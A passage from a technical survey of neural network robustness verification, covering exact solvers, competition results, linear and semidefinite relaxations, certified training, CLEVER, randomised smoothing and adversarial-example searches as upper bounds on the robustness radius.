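| 0.475 | robust | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| 0.5875 | robust | 0.5875 | 0.7 |
| 0.64375 | adversarial example at (0.63, −0.13) | 0.5875 | 0.63 |
| 0.60875 | robust | 0.60875 | 0.63 |

After four queries the gap is about 0.02, and the true radius of 0.625 lies inside it. More halvings would narrow the gap without closing it, but the adversarial example gives a faster method. Both ReLUs are active at (0.63, −0.13), and the linear formula for that pattern gives a distance of 0.625 to the nearest tie. One can immediately set U to this value, and a proof at a radius just below it then completes the measurement.

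In practice every query has a time limit. A timeout gives no information about r*, so L and U don't change. The procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues then tries the radius a quarter of the way up from L, then a quarter of the way down from U, then an eighth from each end, and so on until a query finishes in time. If the second query in the table had timed out, the next radius would have been about 0.531. Moving away from the middle makes sense if the middle is near r*, where queries tend to be hardest. Just below r*, the worst-case margin is almost zero, so only very tight bounds can prove it is positive. Just above r*, the adversarial examples fill a tiny part of the region, so they are hard to find.

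If too many queries time out, the search ends with the bounds more than δ apart, but both are still valid. If the program counted every timeout as an adversarial example, U could fall below r* and would then no longer be a valid upper bound.

### Splitting ReLUs only when necessary

In the example network, class B first ties with the predicted class at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.75, 0.625 or 1, depending on which of the two ReLUs are active. If neither is active, it never ties. A query at ε tests whether any of these distances is at most ε. None is at most 0.6, one is at most 0.64, and two are at most 0.8. A large network has too many activation patterns to list this way.

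*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver of the same name that delays splitting as long as possible. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. The solver then corrects these violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when corrections are not enough, and many ReLUs never need a split.

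Take the query at ε = 0.6, where x1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 1.1. The solver might begin at (0, 0.5) with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5. These values give B a score of 2.5 and satisfy every linear constraint, but the first sum is −0.5, so h1 should be 0. Lowering h1 to 0 leaves B with a score of only 0.5. Raising the first sum to 1 is impossible, because x1 − x2 cannot exceed 0.7. If other repairs fail as well, the solver splits on the first ReLU:

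- **Inactive.** Since h1 = 0, h2 must be at least 2, but x1 + x2 cannot exceed 1.7.
- **Active.** Since h1 is at most 0.7, h2 must be at least 0.6, so the second ReLU is active too. B's score is then 3·x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 1.9.

B cannot reach 2 in either case, so the network is robust at 0.6. One split was enough for two ReLUs because the bounds in each case determined whether the second one was active.

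The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* reports that the solver could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods, though these were still small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 45 networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, on which the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. These queries concern safety rules over ranges of flight conditions, not changes around a single input, but the verifier's task has the same form.

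Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also works by case splitting, and Elsaleh and colleagues used it for their measurements of the radius.

### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

Most modern verifiers use a form of branch and bound that differs from a MIP solver's mainly in how it computes bounds. A general MIP solver solves a linear program at each branch. A specialised verifier usually propagates linear bounds through the network's layers instead. This gives looser bounds but is much faster, so the verifier can examine many more branches.

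For a fixed radius, the verifier searches the region for the smallest margin. It discards a branch if the lower bound on the margin is positive, and it stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin. Once it has fixed every ReLU in a branch, it can easily solve that branch exactly, so the search always ends.

For the example network at ε = 0.6, simple intervals give an upper bound of 2·0.7 + 1.7 = 3.1 on B's score, so the first attempt is inconclusive. When the first ReLU is inactive, the bound falls to 1.7, and the verifier discards half of the activation patterns at once.

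The most successful verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The α part tightens the linear bounds by gradient ascent, and the β part incorporates the choices made at each split into the bounds. The verifier runs these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cuts, and for smaller networks it can switch to a mixed-integer program that starts from the tight bounds the verifier has computed.

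Some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small problems and splits ReLUs for larger networks. Halving the range of one input is effective with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but much less so with thousands of pixels.

The branches can also be sets of pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes, whatever the size of each change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the verifier tries to prove robustness for large groups of sets together and divides only the groups for which the proof fails. With up to five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method. The radius under this measure is a whole number, so a proof for five pixels and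 an adversarial example with six changed pixels would fix it at exactly 6.

### What the hardness results imply

For ReLU networks, the yes-or-no question is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the adversarial example. But a method that answered every such question quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so P would equal NP.

As in Soltanalian's proof, the hard cases come from logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle includes the condition "a or b or not c", where the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The ReLU max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. More ReLUs can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because a − max(0, 2a − 1) is positive there and zero at both ends. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero, so a verifier that was fast on every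 network could solve every such puzzle quickly.

Even approximating the radius is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 distortion of every ReLU network to within a factor of 0.99·ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 6.2 for 512 neurons and 9.1 for 10,000. A fast method may still give a good bound on a particular network, but it cannot guarantee one for every network.

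Binary search finds the radius to a fixed precision in a few yes-or-no queries, so in complexity terms measuring the radius is hardly harder than answering one query. In practice it can be much harder, because the search converges on r*, where the queries are hardest.

Worst-case theorems are also a poor guide to which networks will be hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them. Puzzles of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Yet many of the competition's queries about ordinary trained networks remained unsolved. The theorems do imply that, unless P = NP, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks, so users need to allow for timeouts.

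### Deciding one fixed radius in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. For robustness tasks, whoever proposes the benchmark chooses ε. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing for a timeout. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

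α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, and again in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The 94% needs careful interpretation because nearly a third of the tasks come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks from 2026.

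| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, seven layers of 250 neurons | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

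The number of parameters again predicts difficulty poorly. α,β-CROWN solved every task on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third undecided on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with little room to switch, whereas the transformers contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs, and the proposers had removed the images that a simple linear bound could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the benchmark has hardly any tasks that could expose a false proof.

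SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, shows how much case splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, then computes linear bounds and an optimised version of them, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple search can therefore find most of the counterexamples in the competition, and the more elaborate methods mainly help when the network is robust.

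Competition scores may also overstate how well verifiers perform for an ordinary user, because developers tune their tools to the benchmarks. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested complete verifiers from a user's perspective on 79 MNIST and CIFAR networks. No single verifier was best on every task, and the leading ones often solved different tasks. It can therefore be worth running several in parallel and taking the first answer, though this requires more computing.

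Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. One 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to have provable robustness. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, which took about 35 days of computing. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and differ only in width. At ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for the narrower network and timed out on 6.58%. For the wider one, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The robust accuracy of the narrower network is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wider one is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be more robust even though the verifier certified fewer of its images.

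### Finding the largest radius

None of these competition results measures r*. A proof for a vision transformer at ε = 1/255 shows that the radius is at least 1/255, but it could be only slightly larger or ten times as large. The proposer can choose an ε at which the tasks are neither trivial nor too hard to solve, whereas a search for the radius has to test whichever ε the earlier answers determine, however hard that query is.

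Elsaleh and colleagues ran the full search on 1,000 MNIST test images, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and aiming to find each ℓ∞ radius to within 0.001. Marabou alone succeeded for 160 images. With their improvement it succeeded for 185, and the average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The other searches, more than 80% of the total, ran out of time, although the network is far smaller than most of those in the table. Part of this shortfall is due to the tool, since Marabou is not among the ranked entries in either competition and α,β-CROWN would probably finish more of the searches.

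The improvement reuses work from one query in the next. When the verifier shows that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to an adversarial example, it records the combination as a conflict. Suppose that in the example network it queries ε = 0.7 and first tries the case where h1 is inactive. B then requires x1 + x2 to be at least 2, but the sum cannot exceed 1.9, so "h1 inactive" is a conflict. The conflict also holds at every smaller radius, because a smaller region contains no new inputs. A later query at 0.64 can therefore assume from the start that h1 is active. A conflict may no longer hold at a larger radius, since at ε = 0.75 the sum can reach 2.

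A separate logic solver, CaDiCaL, stores the conflicts and checks the current ReLU states against them at each branch. If the states contradict a stored conflict, Marabou discards the branch. CaDiCaL also checks whether they force the state of another ReLU. On average, Marabou recorded 107.4 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts had an effect only 8.2 times.

The order of a binary search probably explains part of this low yield. Once the verifier has proved robustness at some ε, every later query is at a larger radius, so the conflicts from that proof are never reused, even though a proof examines every branch and so could record the most conflicts. Later queries can reuse conflicts only from queries that ended in an adversarial example or a timeout. Elsaleh and colleagues also point out that their conflicts may include ReLU states that played no part in the contradiction, which makes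 each conflict apply less often than it could.

Reusing conflicts worked better when every new query lay inside an earlier one. In a second experiment, Elsaleh and colleagues verified safety conditions for a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, they cut the input region in half and reused all its conflicts in both halves. The average time over 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up, compared with 1.35-fold for the radius search. A radius search that only moved to smaller values of ε could also reuse every conflict, but it could not use binary search, which keeps the number of queries low.

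## Proving a lower bound without an exact search

A complete verifier eventually finds the right answer, but it can take hours. An incomplete verifier saves time by analysing a simplified version of the network, which allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't. A proof of robustness for the simplified version therefore holds for the real network too, but a proof can fail because of behaviour that exists only in the simplification.

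Simplification can make the certified radius smaller than the exact one. For the example network at (0, 0.5), the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.625, but the crudest method below certifies only 0.25.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. The margin therefore stays positive at any distance below m(x)/L, so r* is at least m(x)/L. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) that the bound also holds for ReLU networks, whose slope jumps where a ReLU switches on or off.

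The formula resembles the one for a linear classifier, but uses L, the steepest slope anywhere, in place of a fixed slope. L is hard to find. The fastest way is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results, as Szegedy and colleagues did. In ℓ∞, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. In the example network, each hidden neuron has weights of size 1 and 1, so the hidden layer's constant is 2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1. The weights 2 and 1 in class B's score give 3. The product is 6 and the margin is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5/6 = 0.25.

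The product is too large because the two layers can't both amplify a change by their maximum amounts at once. h1 rises fastest when x2 is lowered, but h2 rises fastest when x2 is raised. The network's steepest slope in any activation pattern is |3| + |−1| = 4, which certifies a radius of 1.5/4 = 0.375. An overestimate by a factor of 1.5 is tolerable here, but such factors multiply with depth, and ten of them would make the certified radius about 58 times too small.

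Even with the true constant, the lower bound is 0.25 too small. On the shortest path to a tie, x1 rises and x2 falls by equal amounts. For the first 0.25 of that path, the first ReLU is inactive and B's score stays at 0.5. The score then climbs at a rate of 4, so it takes another 0.375 to gain the 1.5 needed for a tie. The bound is only 0.375 because using a single constant applies the full slope from the start.

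### Interval propagation

Interval propagation, which mixed-integer solvers use to choose their constants, can also prove a lower bound on its own. If the box of possible values entering a layer has centre c and half-widths r, the box after the weighted sums has centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. Here W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the added constants. The ReLU then replaces any negative endpoints with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

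For the example network, a perturbation of size ε puts the first sum between −0.5 − 2ε and −0.5 + 2ε, and the second between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. Once ε exceeds 0.25, h1 can be as large as 2ε − 0.5 and h2 as large as 0.5 + 2ε, so B's score is at most

2·(2ε − 0.5) + (0.5 + 2ε) = 6ε − 0.5.

This bound on B reaches A's score of 2 at ε = 5/12, or about 0.417. Unlike the Lipschitz bounds, interval propagation shows that the first ReLU cannot switch on until ε reaches 0.25. Beyond that point, its bound on B rises at a rate of 6, compared with 4 for the true Lipschitz constant, again because intervals ignore that the two sums share x2.

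### The triangle relaxation

To remember the shared inputs, a verifier can keep the weighted sums as exact linear equations and simplify only the ReLUs. Suppose that the sum z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Joining its two ends with a straight line makes a triangle, and the relaxation allows any pair (z, h) inside it:

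- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

A mixed-integer program with separate bounds l and u has this same relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that it is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over a known range. All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the highest score that B could reach.

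At ε = 0.5, the first sum of the example network ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. Its triangle has corners (−1.5, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the upper edge is h1 ≤ (z1 + 1.5)/4. The second sum ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and its upper edge is h2 ≤ 0.75·(z2 + 0.5). The linear program finds its maximum at the input (0.5, 1). z1 is −0.5 there, so the true h1 is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.25. The upper bound on h2 is 1.5, which is also its true value. B's relaxed score is therefore 2·0.25 + 1.5 = 2, which ties with A, although B's true score at that input is 1.5.

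For any ε between 0.25 and 0.75, the relaxed maximum is 4ε, so the certified radius is 0.5. The remaining error comes entirely from the first triangle, which allows a ReLU that is switched off to have nonzero output.

### Backward linear bounds

Solving linear programs for every neuron of a large network is slow. CROWN, the method that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, avoids the linear programs by allowing only one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. It works backwards from the output:

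1. Find the range l to u of every weighted sum, starting with the first layer.
2. Write B's score, or the margin, as a weighted sum of the last hidden outputs.
3. Replace each output by one of its two lines. For an upper bound, an output with a positive weight takes its upper line and one with a negative weight takes its lower line.
4. Express the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeat until only the inputs remain.
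5. Maximise the resulting linear expression over the permitted inputs, which takes only the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers.

For the example network at ε = 0.5, both hidden outputs have positive weights in B's score, so both take their upper lines. Substituting gives

B ≤ 2·(z1 + 1.5)/4 + 0.75·(z2 + 0.5) = 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.125.

The maximum over the box is again 2, at (0.5, 1). CROWN matches the linear program here because only the upper edges matter. In a deeper network some weights are negative, so CROWN also needs a lower line. The triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and a single line h ≥ a·z with a between 0 and 1 cannot reproduce both. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives this line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN sets the slope a separately for each neuron, which produces larger certified radii, and α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes.

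In their paper on fast certification, Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lin was at least a hundred times faster than methods that solve linear programs and gave bounds of similar quality. Its bounds were much better than those from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants.

### A limit on neuron-by-neuron relaxations

By 2019 researchers had proposed many fast verifiers of this kind, some of which used the dual of the linear program. Salman and colleagues proved that none of them, primal or dual, can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron. They then measured how tight that best bound is. Computing the tightest ranges requires solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron, so they used a cluster of 1,000 processors, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

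For networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the table shows the share of MNIST test images that each method could not prove to be both correctly classified and robust. The exact verifier's column gives a range where the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | Exact verifier | Best triangle relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
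| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

That computation improved the results by only about ten percentage points on the first two networks. The true figure for the adversarially trained network is at most 34.37%, so on at least 27% of the test images the network was robust but the best triangle relaxation failed to prove it.

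Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified ℓ∞ radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation an attack could find. They could run this test on only ten images per data set, and part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations. But the table also shows a gap, and it compares the methods with an exact one.

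The limit applies only to methods that relax each ReLU using only the range of its own z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that enters it. For the example network, this means bounding h1 as a function of x1 and x2 over their box. At the corner (0.5, 1), the tighter relaxation allows only the true output, 0, so the false tie disappears and the certified radius rises from 0.5 to the exact 0.625. The relaxation isn't exact in general, because the input ranges for later layers are loose, but a fast algorithm that uses some of its extra constraints outperformed the best possible method under the old limit. Branch and bound also avoids the limit, because a ReLU with a fixed state needs no relaxation.

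### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation tracks how quantities vary together. It starts by describing the ReLU exactly with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. The product equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits on the inputs become x1² ≤ ε² and (x2 − 0.5)² ≤ ε².

The next step is to list the quantities 1, x1, x2, h1 and h2 and give every pairwise product, such as x1·x2 or h1·x2, its own entry in a five-by-five table. The constraints are then linear in the entries. If each entry had to equal the actual product, the problem would be as hard as before. The relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the five quantities, computed from the table, is never negative. This condition is convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

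On the example network this certifies a radius of about 0.606. At the input (0.5, 1), which caused the triangle's false tie, both inputs are at their limits when ε = 0.5. This fixes the squares of x1 and x2 in the table and forces h1 to be 0. Some slack remains away from the corners, so the certified radius falls just short of 0.625.

Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite one, for example when a layer has only one neuron. The bigger drawback of semidefinite relaxations is the computation they need, because the table grows with the square of the number of neurons. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) therefore try a fast linear method first and use a semidefinite one only on the inputs that remain. On one MNIST network, an attack showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust. The linear method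 certified 14% and the semidefinite method 22%, the latter in 156 minutes. Together they certified 36% in 72 minutes. The combination certified more images than the semidefinite method alone because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some images that the linear method could certify. A newer method, SDP-CROWN, adds semidefinite constraints to CROWN's backward pass. Maleki and colleagues describe it as much tighter than CROWN and still usable on deep networks.

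### Training a network that is easy to certify

Another approach changes the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Robust training would ideally minimise the worst loss within ε of each training image, but computing that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find, which may be lower than the true worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed by interval propagation.

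Such training rewards weights that make a network easier to certify, as a change to the example network shows. If the weight of h1 in B's score fell from 2 to 0, B's score would be just h2, and interval propagation would certify 0.75, which is exactly the new network's radius. Even the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound would find it. But the network would no longer use one of its two ReLUs. Something similar happens in practice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, quote the developers of an early certified-training method, who found that many of their networks' weights became exactly zero.

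Training with loose interval bounds works better than training with tighter ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier work. Tighter relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change, so it is hard to minimise, and only interval-based training produces networks on which the bounds become tight. The best recent methods mix an interval bound with an adversarial loss and use a complete verifier for the final proof.

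Melis and colleagues apply this method using a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. The student learns to give perturbed images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while an interval bound keeps the student's robustness provable. The table compares teachers and students with the same seven-layer architecture. "Under attack" is the accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

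| Data and ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under attack | Student, clean | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

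On MNIST, the guarantee barely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduces clean accuracy by nearly 20 points, and the student still has a certificate for little more than a third of the images. The student's main advantage is that its robustness can be proved. Its certified accuracy is only about one to three points below its accuracy under attack. α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for any teacher within 1,000 seconds each, so a teacher's robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below its accuracy under attack. The teachers may well be more robust than the students on the colour images, but nobody can currently prove it.

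Melis and colleagues also list SortNet, which reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its architecture guarantees that no score can change faster than the input does. The difference between two scores can therefore change at most twice as fast as the input, so half the margin is a certified radius. A Lipschitz bound isn't crude if the designer builds the network around it. However, SortNet does much worse than the student networks at the two smaller colour-image settings.

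Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255, only half a point less than the newest student, although its clean accuracy is about five points lower. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched systematically for good training settings and found that the older methods had often been poorly tuned. They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse, so published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high.

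Certified training makes networks faster to verify. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds without changing which settings were best. For one method at a perturbation radius of 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Estimating a Lipschitz constant by sampling

For a large network with ordinary training, these proofs may all fail or certify only a very small radius. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that uses the Lipschitz bound again but estimates the constant from samples. It draws random points within a distance R of the input and computes the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each one. The original experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the largest norm from each batch.

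The true maximum slope is probably larger than any in the sample. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest value in a big sample can follow only three types of distribution. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution to the 500 batch maxima and uses its upper end as the estimate of L. The score is the smaller of m(x)/L and R.

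In the example network with R = 0.7, the slope is 4 on about a fifth of the box and at most 2 elsewhere. A few dozen samples would almost certainly include a point where the slope is 4, and the score would be 0.375, a correct lower bound. If every sample missed that region, the slope estimate would be 2 and the score would be 0.7, which is more than the true radius. In a network with thousands of inputs, the steep regions may be far too small for random points to hit.

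Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on three ImageNet classifiers by comparing each image's score with the size of the perturbation an attack needed to change the image's classification to a chosen class. A valid lower bound cannot exceed that size. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the ℓ2 score exceeded it on at most 4% of the images. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded it on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, though usually by a small amount.

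Goodfellow (2018) raised a more fundamental objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, arguing that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a bound. He considered a network that first rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects what the network does, but it makes the margin a step function, flat almost everywhere. The slope is therefore zero at every random sample, and CLEVER rates a fragile network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and makes the score just as misleading. Numerical rounding inside an ordinary network can have the same effect without any warning to the user.

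CLEVER's developers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know their own network, and who can therefore see the rounding step and compute slopes as if it were absent, as attackers also do. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using coarser colours and JPEG compression as preprocessing steps that hide slopes. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression. The preprocessing therefore did not make the network look more robust than it was.

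The reply deals with known obstacles, but Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about the problem might be able to work around it, and the reply does not answer his main point. The Inception-v3 scores were too high even without a staircase, and the method does not limit how far a score can exceed r*. CLEVER is best treated as an estimate for comparing networks, since it cannot prove that a network is safe.

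### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it produces a guarantee with a stated probability of error. The guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier built from any base classifier, not to the base classifier itself. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input value.

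Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class and pB the probability for the runner-up. Call the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p the normal quantile of p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

(σ/2) × (normal quantile of pA − normal quantile of pB).

If we know only pA, the largest possible pB is 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to σ times the normal quantile of pA. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the quantile is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

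Of all the base classifiers that choose class A with probability pA, the most fragile is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, moving the input a distance d towards the boundary brings it d/σ standard deviations closer, and class A keeps its majority until d reaches σ times the normal quantile of pA. Every other base classifier with the same pA is at least as robust, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's weights or architecture. No larger distance can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

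For the example network with σ = 0.5, about 93% of noisy copies of (0, 0.5) get class A, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.74 for the smoothed classifier. This guarantee does not apply to the base network, whose exact ℓ2 radius is 0.791. A base network may have an adversarial example right next to the input, in a region so small that noise almost never lands there, and the smoothed classifier can still have a large certified radius.

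Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on pA. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. For a lower bound of 0.9, about 90.3% of the 100,000 copies must agree with the guess. Even if all of them agree, the sample size limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ.

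Smoothing works for very large networks because it only has to run the base network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, taking 110 seconds per image. It was correct on 67% of the test images without any perturbation, and both correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 49%. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images. Other methods have since produced proofs for VGG-16 on such images in the 2026 competition, but some of these proofs allow only one pixel to change.

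More noise permits larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each value by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. An ℓ2 certificate of that radius therefore guarantees almost nothing in ℓ∞. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of different shapes, including regions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

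Sampling can also test a weaker property of the original network. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to test whether the share of failing points around an input is below a chosen limit. This suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it does not give a lower bound on r*, because even a tiny share of failing points can include an adversarial example.

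## Adversarial examples as upper bounds on the radius

The distance from an input to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the robustness radius, because the nearest adversarial example can be no farther away. Checking an example takes a single run of the network, so upper bounds can be found even for networks too large to verify. Researchers use the term "attacks" for programs that search for adversarial examples, even when they run them only to measure the radius.

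An attack that finds no adversarial example gives no bound on the radius. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but defending the claim means showing that no attack can succeed. A successful attack gives an upper bound, but it may be a loose one. An adversarial example at distance 40 is compatible with a radius of 39 or 1, so the bound's usefulness depends on how well the search minimized the distance.

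### How minimum-distance searches work

The condition "the network chooses class t" is either true or false, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For a perturbation r, they minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, t),

where the loss is high when class t has a low probability. If c is too large, the search barely leaves the original image. If c is too small, the search reaches class t but wastes distance on the way. They therefore repeat the search with different values of c. This would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss usually has many separate valleys, and the search can end in the wrong one.

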